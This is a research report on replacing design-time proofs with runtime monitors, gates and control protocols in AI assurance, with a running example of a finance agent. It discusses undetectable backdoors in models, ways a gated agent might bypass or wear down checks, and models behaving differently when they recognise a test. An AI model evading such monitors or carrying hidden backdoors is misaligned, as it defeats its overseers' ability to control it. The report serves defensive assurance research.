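# Replacing Design-Time Proofs with Runtime Checks in AI Assurance

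## The trade and the argument for it

Assurance is the branch of engineering that uses evidence to establish whether a system will behave as it should. For safety-critical software, such as an airliner's flight controls, engineers do most of this work before the software goes into service. They analyse the design, prove what they can, test the rest and submit the results to a regulator. Alternatively, they can leave part of the system unproved, check what that part does while it runs, and keep a fallback ready to take over when a check fails. The two approaches have coexisted for decades, often in the same machine. For large AI models, the second approach is now a candidate to replace the first, because nobody can yet prove much about how such a model will behave and companies are deploying them anyway.

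### Proofs, tests and runtime checks

Suppose a company gives its finance staff an AI agent, a language model that can take actions such as opening files and sending email. The agent may read customer records but must not send them outside the company. In this example, the agent is the *component*, the part of the system whose good behaviour is in question.

A *specification* is an exact statement of what the component or system must or must not do, and "must not send them outside" is too loose to be one. A first attempt might be "no email to an outside address contains the value of any field in a customer record". A program can test for that, but the rule misses some leaks. An email mentioning that a certain wholesaler in Leeds owes roughly forty thousand pounds would pass because it copies no field exactly, yet it still leaks the record.

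*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a *run* as the possibly infinite sequence of a system's states or actions. The finance agent opens a record, writes a summary, emails it to a colleague, opens the next record, and so on until someone switches it off. Anyone watching sees only a finite beginning of the run.

A *design-time proof* is a demonstration, made before use, that every possible run meets the specification. For the finance agent, it would have to cover every request that staff might type, every document the agent might open (including one in which an outsider has planted instructions), and every possible sequence of reading and sending. Testing the agent on ten thousand requests, some of them deliberately hostile, would show the company only how it behaves on those requests. A *runtime check* tests what the component does or proposes during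 a run, and its result applies only to that run. For example, a small program between the agent and the mail server could compare each outgoing message with the customer database.

Checking one run of a system is much easier than proving something about all its possible runs. Leucker and Schallhart treat checking as determining whether one sequence belongs to the set of allowed sequences (membership), and proving as determining whether everything the component could ever do lies inside that set (inclusion). For nondeterministic finite automata, a standard class of abstract machines, membership is NLOGSPACE-complete, so computers can solve it quickly, while inclusion is PSPACE-complete, and nobody has a fast general method for it. Checking also works on a black box because it needs only a record of what the system did, whereas a proof needs a model of the system.

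Runtime checking covers less than a proof. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, a textbook chapter, notes that the method analyses a single run and leaves the others unexamined. The argument for the trade is that this matters less than it might seem, because a run that never happens can't harm a customer. If a check accompanies every run that does happen and stops each violation before it takes effect, no records leave the company, which is the same result a proof would have given. Nearly all the difficulty lies in stopping each violation in time.

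### The forms a check can take

Whatever carries out a runtime check is a *checker*. It may be a few lines of code, another AI model or a person.

A *monitor* is a checker that watches for problems and raises an alarm but does not stop the action. Software that scans the finance agent's sent mail and alerts the security team is a monitor, and its alert arrives after the record has been sent. A *gate* is a checker that every proposed action must pass before it takes effect. The same software becomes a gate if the mail server delivers only the messages that the software has cleared.

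In *trusted editing*, a trusted component rewrites the output of an untrusted one before anyone uses it. For example, the company might have a smaller model, which it has better reason to trust, remove customer details from each draft. A *tripwire* is a check that halts the system when a chosen sign of danger appears. The company could create a fake customer record that no legitimate task requires, and shut the agent down if it opens that record.

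A *control protocol* combines such pieces into a fixed arrangement of trusted and untrusted components, checks and responses, meant to keep a system safe even if the untrusted part misbehaves. A protocol for the finance agent might have the small model score every outgoing email for suspicion, send the few most suspicious to a human reviewer and release the rest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, lists this kind of oversight as a research frontier, with people and weaker but relatively trusted systems watching over smarter untrusted ones. According to the same document, simpler monitoring is already "nearly ubiquitous" among the most advanced AI systems, though its rigour varies.

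### From security monitors to runtime certification

The idea is much older than modern AI. In 1972 a planning study for the US Air Force introduced the reference monitor, a mechanism that allows or denies every access a program attempts to protected data. John Rushby later analysed which properties such a mechanism can guarantee, and Fred Schneider and others developed the analysis for security. In control engineering, Lui Sha's Simplex architecture paired a complex, unverified controller with a simple, verified one. The name "runtime verification" dates from a 2001 workshop, and researchers in that field build tools that generate monitors automatically from formal specifications.

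It was still unclear what these methods could contribute to official approval. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) describes certification as a judgement that the risks of using a system in a particular setting are acceptable. Regulators had traditionally made that judgement on the finished system, with every design document available for scrutiny. But developers were settling their systems' final configuration later and later, and some adaptive systems changed their own functions in operation. Rushby proposed moving part of the judgement to runtime.

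The proposal relies on the *assurance case*, a structured argument that leads from evidence to explicit claims about a system. Rushby writes its elements as theorems of the form

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

which reads: under assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, the design S satisfies requirement R. Engineers prove the theorem in advance. Some of the assumptions concern the world in which the system will operate, and nobody can prove those at a desk, but a monitor can sometimes check them in service. The system can also carry monitors for the safety claims themselves and for behaviour unlike anything seen in testing. Part of the evidence then arrives during operation, and this is what Rushby called, "somewhat provocatively", runtime certification.

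Rushby acknowledged that runtime checks have limits. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth went through a series of wild excursions after a navigation unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart algorithm assumed that at most one would be faulty. Rushby judged that monitoring this assumption at runtime would not have been feasible, because a system cannot always detect which of its parts are faulty.

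The paper states, "We do not argue that runtime methods should replace traditional, pre-deployment methods". Rushby's reason was that the traditional methods worked. Accidents had become rare in the conditions designers anticipated, so attention could turn to those they had not anticipated, which runtime checks were meant to handle. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) takes a similar view of AI agents, treating runtime assurance as a necessary layer of validation that cannot replace the evidence gathered before and after it. But Rushby's caveat depends on each component of aircraft software having been through an exacting process before any monitor checked it, and it is much harder to honour without that process.

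### Why AI makes the trade attractive

AI removes the basis for design-time proof, first because the models are opaque. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, treat near-complete understanding of how a system works as central to traditional assurance. Training a neural network adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs look right, but it doesn't explain why the network works.

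Testing cannot fill the gap, as Bloomfield and Rushby's arithmetic shows. Catastrophic failures of an airliner must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. If nothing else is known about a system, n hours without failure give it about an even chance of running another n without failing. Supporting a billion hours by testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours of tests, or some 115,000 years. Aircraft makers can manage with less because they have independent reasons to think their software is sound. If they are already 95 per cent confident that it contains no dangerous faults, n hours without failure make about another 10n likely. A new type also starts with few aircraft, so its maker can begin with a modest target and use each year of service as evidence for the next. With an opaque model, the opacity that rules out a proof also removes the independent reasons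 for confidence, so the same tests are weaker evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby think such a model may not qualify for the tenfold multiplier at all.

A proof about one version of a model also does not carry over to the next, and developers retrain models far faster than anyone can re-certify a whole system. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe engineers' hope that, if they put a gate in front of a learned component, the safety case will attach to the gate, so that the component behind it "may be retrained, updated, or replaced" without a new safety argument. Wan and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, nobody had stated precisely when this hope is justified, and that a common way of certifying gates violates the conditions that would justify it.

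It is also hard to specify what a proof should establish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes fundamental limits on specifying how an AI system should behave, even for a single user whose preferences are fixed and well defined. Getting language models to write the specifications has not solved this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck of the field. It cites a benchmark on which models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language, and only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations kept the intended meaning.

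A runtime check also needs a specification, but it can work with a narrower one than a design-time proof needs. The company in the example can write down roughly what must not be sent by email, even though it could never write down what makes a good financial summary. This advantage applies when the harm comes from crossing a boundary that someone can define, and it shrinks when the harm lies in the content, as with a summary that misleads the finance director.

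Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, draw the same line. They treat the AI as a source of arbitrary actions and prove that the software around it lets through only those that satisfy a stated policy. The method covers unauthorised network traffic and destructive file operations, but not truthfulness. Although the trade's name suggests that proof is given up, their work still relies on one. It applies to conventional software that engineers know how to verify, instead of a model that nobody understands.

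### The case for giving up on the component

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) state the position most bluntly in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They call aligning a model, or making its own behaviour match what people intend, an intractable problem for opaque systems. Training suppresses bad outputs imperfectly because there are "huge numbers of individually rare defects". Their advice is to "stop trying to align AI models in pursuit of Safe AI" and to engineer systems that use AI safely, with the model as an untrusted black box and external checks around it. They also ask for defence in depth, so that no single failure can cause an accident, and for checkers that differ in kind from the systems they check.

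Rushby's position has changed less since the 2008 paper than it seems. Bloomfield and Rushby still want an assurance case for the whole system, but they would rely on external checks instead of trying to establish that the AI component is trustworthy.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that how well their advice works depends on how much of the system is AI. A self-driving car is at one end of the range. It contains plenty of ordinary engineering and can carry guards built from ordinary software, though even there a guard may need AI to perceive the road. A general-purpose language model that can act, doing whatever a person at a computer might do, is at the other end. They write that it is not easy to specify correctness for such a system or to check for it. The finance agent belongs at this end, along with most of the agents that companies are now deploying, so their advice is weakest where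 demand for it is growing. They also set superintelligence aside as a remote threat, so their short paper does not address a component that actively works against its checker.

Ng, Han and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from accident records in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026). They collected 52 documented incidents from March 2016 to January 2026 and judged which layer of the surrounding software could have prevented or mitigated each one. The incidents are fair evidence that such layers are often missing, but weaker evidence that the layers would have worked, because that depends on the researchers' own judgements about what could have happened.

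Others want guarantees about the AI itself, notably in the research programme called Guaranteed Safe AI.

### Five conditions

None of these authors sets out the whole argument for the trade in one place, though Wan and colleagues come close for physical control systems. The version below is a synthesis of the conditions that recur across security, safety engineering and recent work on AI agents. A runtime check can replace a proof of the component if:

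1. The checker can enforce the property during a run. This calls for a *safety property*, a requirement that something bad never happens, whose violation shows at a definite point in the run. "No record leaves the company" is one. "The agent eventually answers every query" is a *liveness property*, a requirement that something good eventually happens, which no finite stretch of a run can violate. A gate never meets an action that it could block to prevent the failure.

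2. There is *no bypass*: the component has no way to act except through the gate. If the finance agent can also fill in web forms, a perfect check on its email protects nothing. Moon and Varshney's guarantee rests on an assumption of this kind.

3. The checker observes enough to tell a bad action from a harmless one. A gate that examines one email at a time will pass a customer's name on Monday and that customer's balance on Tuesday. Dantas and colleagues found that the guarantees of runtime monitoring for agents cover only single steps or short horizons. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded agent behaviour through formal monitors, and concluded that their value depends as much on what the record contains as on what the specification language can express.

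4. The checker's error rate holds for whatever the component submits. Checkers have a *miss rate*, the share of bad actions that they let through, and a *false alarm rate*, the share of harmless actions that they flag or block. The company will probably measure both on ordinary emails. An agent that rewords a blocked message and tries again, whether from malice or plain persistence, does not produce ordinary emails.

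5. The system can reach a safe fallback in time. A *fallback* is the action or state to which the system turns when a check fails. For email it costs almost nothing: hold the message and ask a person. A car at speed in traffic has no equivalent of holding the message.

Together, the conditions limit the chance of a leak. Suppose a record is about to leave the company. A definite action would send it (condition 1), and that action has to come to the gate (condition 2). The gate has the information it needs to recognise the action (condition 3) and misses it no more often than its stated miss rate, whatever the agent has done to the message (condition 4). When the gate recognises the action, the system falls back to a safe state (condition 5). The chance of a leak is therefore at most the chance of a miss at some point in the run plus the chance that the fallback fails. The argument does not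 depend on how the agent works, who trained it or what it is trying to do, which makes it attractive for opaque components.

The conclusion is weaker than a proof in one respect, because it leaves some probability of failure unless the checker never misses. It also shifts the burden of evidence. Before the system goes live, someone has to show that the gate and the fallback work and that the agent cannot bypass the gate. The conclusion also doesn't show that the agent is useful. A gate that blocks every email satisfies all five conditions with a miss rate of zero, but its false alarm rate is 100 per cent, and the finance staff would soon want it switched off because it would block every legitimate email.

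## What proof before deployment can offer for an AI component

A company that relies on a runtime gate stops trying to prove anything about the agent behind it. How much assurance it gives up depends on what anyone could have proved before deployment. Engineers can prove quite a lot about some small neural networks, but almost nothing about a language model that reads customer records and sends email. Cryptographers have also shown that even a full inspection of a finished model can miss a fault that someone has hidden in it.

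### What a proof about a network needs

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the task in one line. A network computes a function f. Given a set of inputs X and a property ψ of the outputs, a verifier must establish that

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

The property ψ must be a mathematical statement about the network's numerical outputs, the input set X must have definite boundaries, and f must be the computation that will actually run. Verifiers usually search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates ψ. If they show that none exists, they have proved the property.

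The most studied property is *local robustness*. A classifier that correctly labels a photograph as a stop sign is locally robust at that photograph if it keeps the label whenever the brightness of each pixel changes by no more than some small amount ε. There are too many altered versions to test one by one, so a verifier computes the range of outputs the network can produce for the whole set at once.

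Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a toy example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the second adds them to give z. Suppose the label doesn't change as long as z stays below 3. The method that needs the least computation tracks only the range of each quantity. Since y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2, it bounds z between −4 and 4, which doesn't rule out a change of label. But y₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and y₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1, so they can't both be 2 at once. A method called CROWN tracks such dependencies and reduces z to 2x₁, which never exceeds 2, so the property is proved. Both methods are sound, meaning that they never certify a false property, but either may return "unknown".

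Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. The most common, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a neuron's input could have either sign, the verifier may have to treat the two cases separately, and k such neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ combinations. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers split the problem into cases until they reach an answer or run out of time.

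Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but computers round, so a proof about the mathematical network may not hold for the network that runs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes inputs so close to a boundary that whether they count as violations depends on the software version and the order of the arithmetic. The organisers fixed one reference version so that everyone would at least get the same answer.

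### What current verifiers can prove

The competition, held in July 2026, is the best guide to the state of the art. Thirteen tools attempted 3,373 problems in its main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108. The organisers marked none of Vibecheck's answers wrong, but they found wrong answers, or missing or invalid counterexamples, from eight other tools. The winner had one such error.

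The winner's results on six of the benchmarks show how much depends on the network and the property:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Result for α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Limits on the advice over ranges of flight states | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Safety conditions over the whole range of states | 6 proved, 6 refuted |
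| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same label throughout a region around a sentence | 418 proved, 662 refuted |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives tiny pixel changes | 123 proved, 77 unsettled |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives pixel changes | 0 proved, 36 refuted, 9 unsettled |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to some or all pixels | 18 proved |

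Size alone does not determine how many of a network's properties can be proved. VGG16 is the largest network in the table, and the winner proved every property set for it. The vision transformers are almost 2,000 times smaller and had been cut to two or three layers to make them manageable, yet the winner left more than a third of their problems unsolved. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, contain more kinds of nonlinear step, and each is harder to bound. The proposers had also removed the easy cases and most of those where a counterexample could be found, so the 61.5 per cent success rate is for hard problems. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but a benchmark with so few counterexamples is unlikely to expose a tool that certifies false properties.

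Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With the larger of two permitted pixel changes, one classifier labelled 57 per cent of the test images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for only 35 per cent.

Most of these proofs are also local, so a proof that one photograph keeps its label when the pixels shift doesn't cover the next photograph. An operator could run the verifier on each new input, but that would be a runtime check. The safety certificates cover every state within fixed bounds, but those systems have only two to six state variables, so a full design-time proof is available for little beyond small controllers.

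### Language models, and properties nobody can state

Much less has been proved about language models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked mainly on GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. They replaced words with synonyms and computed bounds for one layer at a time, because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". Joining the layers into one proof requires every possible output of one layer to fall within the set of inputs assumed for the next. At layer 6, the sets they used were about five times too small. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) obtained certified bounds for the attention mechanism in the first two layers of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2.

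Memory is part of the difficulty. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the verifier has computed any bounds. They split the calculation between two processors, which halved the peak memory on each, but the bounds became too loose to be useful on a deeper network. A second scheme left the bounds unchanged and saved 34 to 39 per cent. These savings help, but the number of cases still grows exponentially.

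A better verifier might also show that a component is not robust. Ladner and Althoff swapped a single word for a synonym in each of a set of sentences, and GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word for 21 per cent of them. GPT-2 is not robust to the swap in those sentences, so no amount of computing power can prove that it is.

One option is to seek a weaker guarantee. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that work on verifying transformers has concentrated on robustness and neglected rare unsafe outputs, and it proposes rigorous bounds on their probability. Such a bound would be useful, but it still allows some unsafe outputs, and someone has to define "unsafe" first.

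Defining the property to be proved is a separate obstacle, which faster computers won't remove. Suppose the company wanted a proof that its finance agent is honest. The property ψ has to be a test on the agent's output, but an honest speaker says what it believes, and there is no agreed way to read a network's beliefs from its weights. Truth is no easier to test, because whether "the wholesaler has paid" is true depends on the wholesaler's bank transfer, which appears nowhere in f or X. Harmlessness depends on what people do with the output, since the same list of overdue accounts can help a credit controller or a fraudster.

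Researchers have tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable concepts, but Ladner and Althoff give reason for caution about basing a definition of honesty on those concepts. In their example, the concepts active in a model first suggested a request about growing a pathogen. After a small rewording that kept the meaning, they suggested workplace culture, and an auditor relying on them would have let the request through. Even after retraining one such tool to be more faithful, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee the survival of only two or three of its top 20 concepts when words were replaced with synonyms.

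The sentence classifiers in the table show the current limits of formal statements. One handles users' questions about whether a chatbot is a robot. The proposers generated paraphrases of each question, used a language model to turn them into lists of numbers, and drew a box around the results. The proof covers every point in the box, but not the language model that produced the numbers, paraphrases that fall outside the box, or whether the chatbot then answers truthfully.

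In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view about vehicles and robots that contain large models. They find "severe scalability and specification challenges" in verifying such models directly, and would use formal reasoning only for the parts of a system whose correctness can be specified and checked.

### Faults that inspection cannot find

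Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some of these obstacles are permanent, at least when the people who trained the model are dishonest.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The model does well on the bank's test data, but it contains a *backdoor*, which lets the firm use a secret key to alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. Whether the bank can detect the backdoor depends on what it can examine.

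If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the firm can hide a backdoor in any model. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption most internet security also relies on. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one application on which the original and backdoored models disagree, so no feasible amount of testing will reveal the backdoor.

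In the second result, the bank has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training, but there are still backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect. This theorem is much narrower, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two simple types of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and it assumes that particular mathematical problems are hard to solve. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the guarantee of undetectability to modern transformer and convolutional networks.

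Undetectable backdoors limit what an efficient verifier can certify. If a training method always produces perfectly robust classifiers, and someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in them, then there is a second classifier that is fragile at every input but that no efficient algorithm can tell from the robust one. An efficient verifier that certified the robust classifier and rejected the fragile one would tell them apart, so no such verifier can exist for that method.

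These results do not rule out proof when the trainer cooperates. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could prove it had run an agreed procedure correctly, using random numbers that the client supplied or could check. That would cost considerably more than ordinary training, and it does not help a client who is also paying for the trainer's expertise in choosing the procedure. The theorems also concern deliberate sabotage by someone with access to the training process or the finished model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes that case from backdoors planted through corrupted training data, which are a more likely concern for a developer that trains its own model on web text.

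### Whether seeing the input helps

A runtime check can use the input that has actually arrived, which no inspector has in advance. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied how much this information helps by framing the question as a game.

The attacker picks a function f from some known class, along with a probability distribution over inputs. One input, drawn at random from that distribution, becomes the trigger. Knowing the trigger, the attacker picks a second function f* from the same class, which must differ from f on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger. It can examine the function in full, and must say which pair it received.

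Assuming that the trigger is random makes a defence possible, because an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. This assumption is also the most open to doubt, since a real attacker would presumably choose the trigger.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend on the *VC dimension* of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. The chance of a wrong answer is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the defender errs in about one game in a thousand, up to a constant factor. The defender relearns the function from random examples. Since the backdoor rarely appears in these examples, the relearned version predicts what the function would have output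 on the suspect input without the backdoor. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the actual output.

Relearning can take far too long. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists whenever a fast learning algorithm does, and sometimes when no such algorithm is known. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to count the steps from the root of the tree to the answer and treat an unusually long path as suspicious, because a rare exception requires one.

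No fast defence works for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. Even when shown the trigger, a fast defender does hardly better than chance. This result assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that two with the same behaviour become indistinguishable. Large neural networks can express very complicated circuits, so the positive results don't guarantee a fast defence for them. But the negative result concerns the worst case, and ordinary training may never produce anything so well hidden.

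Seeing the input makes the defender's task easier, though the two papers study different games. In Goldwasser and colleagues' game, the attacker can turn any input into a trigger by altering it slightly, and the defender has to judge the model as a whole. In the later game, the defender has to judge only one input, and the attacker has to use a trigger picked at random. Goldwasser and colleagues also offer a runtime defence that adds random noise to each input to drown out the attacker's alteration. It works if the defender knows how large the alteration can be, but an attacker who knows the noise in advance can prepare for it.

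Both kinds of defender lack a specification, but the finance company is better placed than the bank. The bank has no independent statement of which loans deserve approval, so it can spot a bad decision only by guessing what an uncompromised model would have output. The finance company's gate checks outgoing email for customer records, which are equally recognisable whether a backdoor, a planted instruction or a mistake put them there.

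### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers think that proof before deployment can still provide most of the assurance, provided it addresses the AI's effects on its surroundings. In the 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm rather than a certainty.

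The world model addresses one of the difficulties above by bringing effects outside the network, such as those of an email or a chemical dose, into the mathematics. But the guarantee then depends on the world model's accuracy, which the proof cannot establish. So even a programme built around proof uses runtime monitors to compare what happens with what the model predicted. If the two diverge, the system falls back to a safer mode.

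Andrew Dickson put the main objection in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs are about symbols, and that for the dangers people care about most, such as engineered diseases, nobody has a model of the world accurate enough for a proof about it to mean much. Supporters reply that the model need not be complete. They say it can be cautious, allowing for more outcomes than will occur, and can cover one narrow use at a time, as engineers' models of bridges and aircraft do. They also expect AI to do much of the work of writing the models and finding the proofs.

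The reply is convincing for a power grid or a factory, where people already have good models, but less so for an agent that deals with the public. Bloomfield and Rushby think that working out what to assume about the environment is often the hardest and most error-prone part of engineering any critical system, with or without AI. Zheng and colleagues, who favour explicit world models, warn that errors in perception carry over into these models, and that in open environments the models' concepts often match physical observations only partly. AI can speed up the search for a proof, but the proof still depends on assumptions that may be false.

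Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

### What a runtime check replaces

Whether replacing design-time proofs with a runtime monitor gives anything up depends on the component. The networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions have 13,000 parameters, and three of the tools in the 2026 competition settled all 186 questions about them, with a limit of about two minutes per question. An engineer who replaced those proofs with a monitor would need to show that the monitor made up for their loss.

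No such proof exists for the finance agent. Without a gate, the company would be relying on tests of the agent and on somebody's judgement that the tests were enough. A runtime check replaces that testing and judgement, so it should be compared with them rather than with a proof. They are weak alternatives, because tests can miss a rare trigger and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

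The gate will need its own evidence, and proof may become useful again here. The work proposing the sentence classifiers suggests that small verified networks could filter what reaches larger ones. Bloomfield and Rushby call for layered guards, the last of which engineers could assure by conventional means. If the company instead measures its gate's miss rate on a sample of emails, it is still relying on tests, but the program being tested has only one job, which is to recognise customer records.

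## Which properties a runtime check can enforce

The argument for runtime checks assumes that the checker can enforce the property during a run, and computer scientists have worked out in some detail when that is true. A gate that looks for customer records in outgoing email can block a message before it is sent, which is the moment the failure would happen. For many of the properties people want from an AI agent, failure has no such definite moment. Nobody can point to the step at which an agent fails to be helpful, or starts to behave better in response to signs that it is being watched.

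### Safety and liveness

In this branch of computer science, a property is a set of allowed runs. A property P is a safety property if every run outside the set goes wrong at some definite point and stays wrong:

for every run σ not in P, some finite beginning of σ has no continuation in P.

Once the finance agent has emailed a customer's balance to a stranger, nothing it does afterwards can make the run acceptable. With a liveness property, by contrast, no finite beginning is beyond repair:

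every finite run has some continuation in P.

An agent that has left queries unanswered for a week might still reply, so a record of that week cannot show a violation.

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in the 1980s that every property of this kind combines a safety property with a liveness property. An instruction such as "resolve this complaint without disclosing another customer's data" has both. A gate might prevent the disclosure, which is the safety part, but it can't make the agent resolve the complaint, which is the liveness part.

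### What a halting gate can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked what an execution monitor can achieve. This is a device that observes a program's steps and can intervene only by halting the program before a step that would break a rule. It is a gate in this report's terms because it acts before the step takes effect.

Schneider's argument starts from the fact that a runtime check has access only to the current run, so its verdict can't depend on what the program would have done in other runs. It can therefore enforce only rules that each run passes or fails on its own.

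The gate also can't base its decision on what the agent will do later. Suppose a rule let the finance agent send a record outside the company as long as it logged the customer's consent afterwards. When the agent tries to send the record, it may be about to log the consent, but the program could also crash straight after sending, which would break the rule. The gate has to reject the unfinished run, and with it every continuation, including those in which the agent would have logged the consent. A halting gate can therefore enforce a rule exactly only if the rule doesn't allow later steps to make up for a bad beginning.

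The gate must also decide after finitely many steps, since a decision due at the end of an endless run would never be made. Every forbidden run therefore has a finite beginning at which the gate rejects it, and every continuation of that beginning is also forbidden. This is the definition of a safety property, so a gate that can only halt a run can enforce only safety properties.

Schneider points out that a runtime check cannot enforce some safety properties because it may lack the memory to track them or the power to stop the relevant events. Enforcement also requires that the program be unable to tamper with the check.

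A gate that enforces a strict rule also enforces every looser rule that the strict one implies. This is useful when nobody can write a test for the rule people want. The company can't test whether an email "reveals a customer's financial position", but it could block every email that contains a customer's name and a number. The stricter rule also blocks some harmless emails, and in the extreme case it forbids everything. Gates for safety properties also combine easily. If the company adds a gate for payments to its gate for email, the pair enforces both rules.

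### A gate with two states

Schneider represents such rules as automata, simple machines that move between states as they read a program's actions. One example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. For the finance agent, the rule becomes "no message leaves after the agent has read a customer record".

The automaton has two states. It starts in "no record read", where it accepts every action, and opening a customer record moves it to "record read". There it accepts every action except sending a message. If the agent tries to send one, the automaton has no move available and the gate halts the run. A short run might go like this:

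| Action the agent proposes | State beforehand | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| Email a meeting reminder | No record read | Allows it |
| Open the Leeds wholesaler's record | No record read | Allows it and changes state |
| Write a summary of the account | Record read | Allows it |
| Email the summary to an outside accountant | Record read | Halts the run |

The gate needs to store only one fact and can work without interpreting the summary. But it would also have halted the run if the last email had been another meeting reminder. And it works only if "send a message" in the automaton covers every way the agent can send one. Schneider warns that there may be many, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target".

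Developers now use refined versions of this rule for AI agents. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests one that lets the agent read any file but tracks what has entered its context, the text the model is working from. The gate blocks an email only when both sensitive data and untrusted input have entered that context. The finance agent could then read a record and write to the accountant, as long as it hadn't also read something from a stranger. Runs took 7.6 to 11.1 seconds on average with the rules in force, compared with 5.3 seconds without them.

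In Schneider's example from electronic commerce, a gate can ensure that, once a customer has paid, the seller's program does nothing except deliver the service. But the gate can't ensure that the service is delivered, because the program might stop before delivering it.

### Deadlines, and events that a gate cannot prevent

On 8 February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London flamed out over Europe. Rushby recounts that the crew found the tanks feeding those engines empty and the tanks for the other two very low, although the aircraft had plenty of fuel elsewhere. They declared an emergency and landed at Amsterdam.

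Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between an aircraft's tanks. Both had known faults, though the aircraft still met the minimum requirements for flight. The system let whichever computer it rated healthier command the pumps, but that computer had a fault that stopped it from sending anything over the data link. It computed the right commands, but the pumps never received them. The backup systems did not start because the computers had not reported that both had failed.

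Checking each computer against its own detailed requirements wouldn't have revealed the problem, because those requirements were faulty. The property that failed at the level of the whole aircraft was that fuel eventually gets pumped, which is a liveness property. Rushby's solution is to add a deadline. "The fuel pumps should activate at least once per hour" is a safety property, since an hour without pumping is a definite bad event that a checker can recognise. Rushby also suggests checking the fuel level in the tanks that feed the engines and the distribution of fuel among the tanks.

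A deadline makes the failure detectable, but Schneider noted that a gate can't enforce a limit in seconds by halting the program, because the clock keeps running after the program stops. A gate can enforce a limit on the program's own steps, because halting the program also stops the count.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this observation into a general test. They divide actions into those that a gate can prevent and those that it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. A gate can enforce a rule only if every violation comes about through an action that it can prevent. They compare two rules:

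- After a failure, nobody may log in for three units of time. A gate can enforce this. It controls neither failures nor the clock, but it can refuse the login.
- The system must deliver on every request within three units of time. A gate cannot enforce this. The violation occurs when the clock ticks past the limit, and by then there is nothing to refuse.

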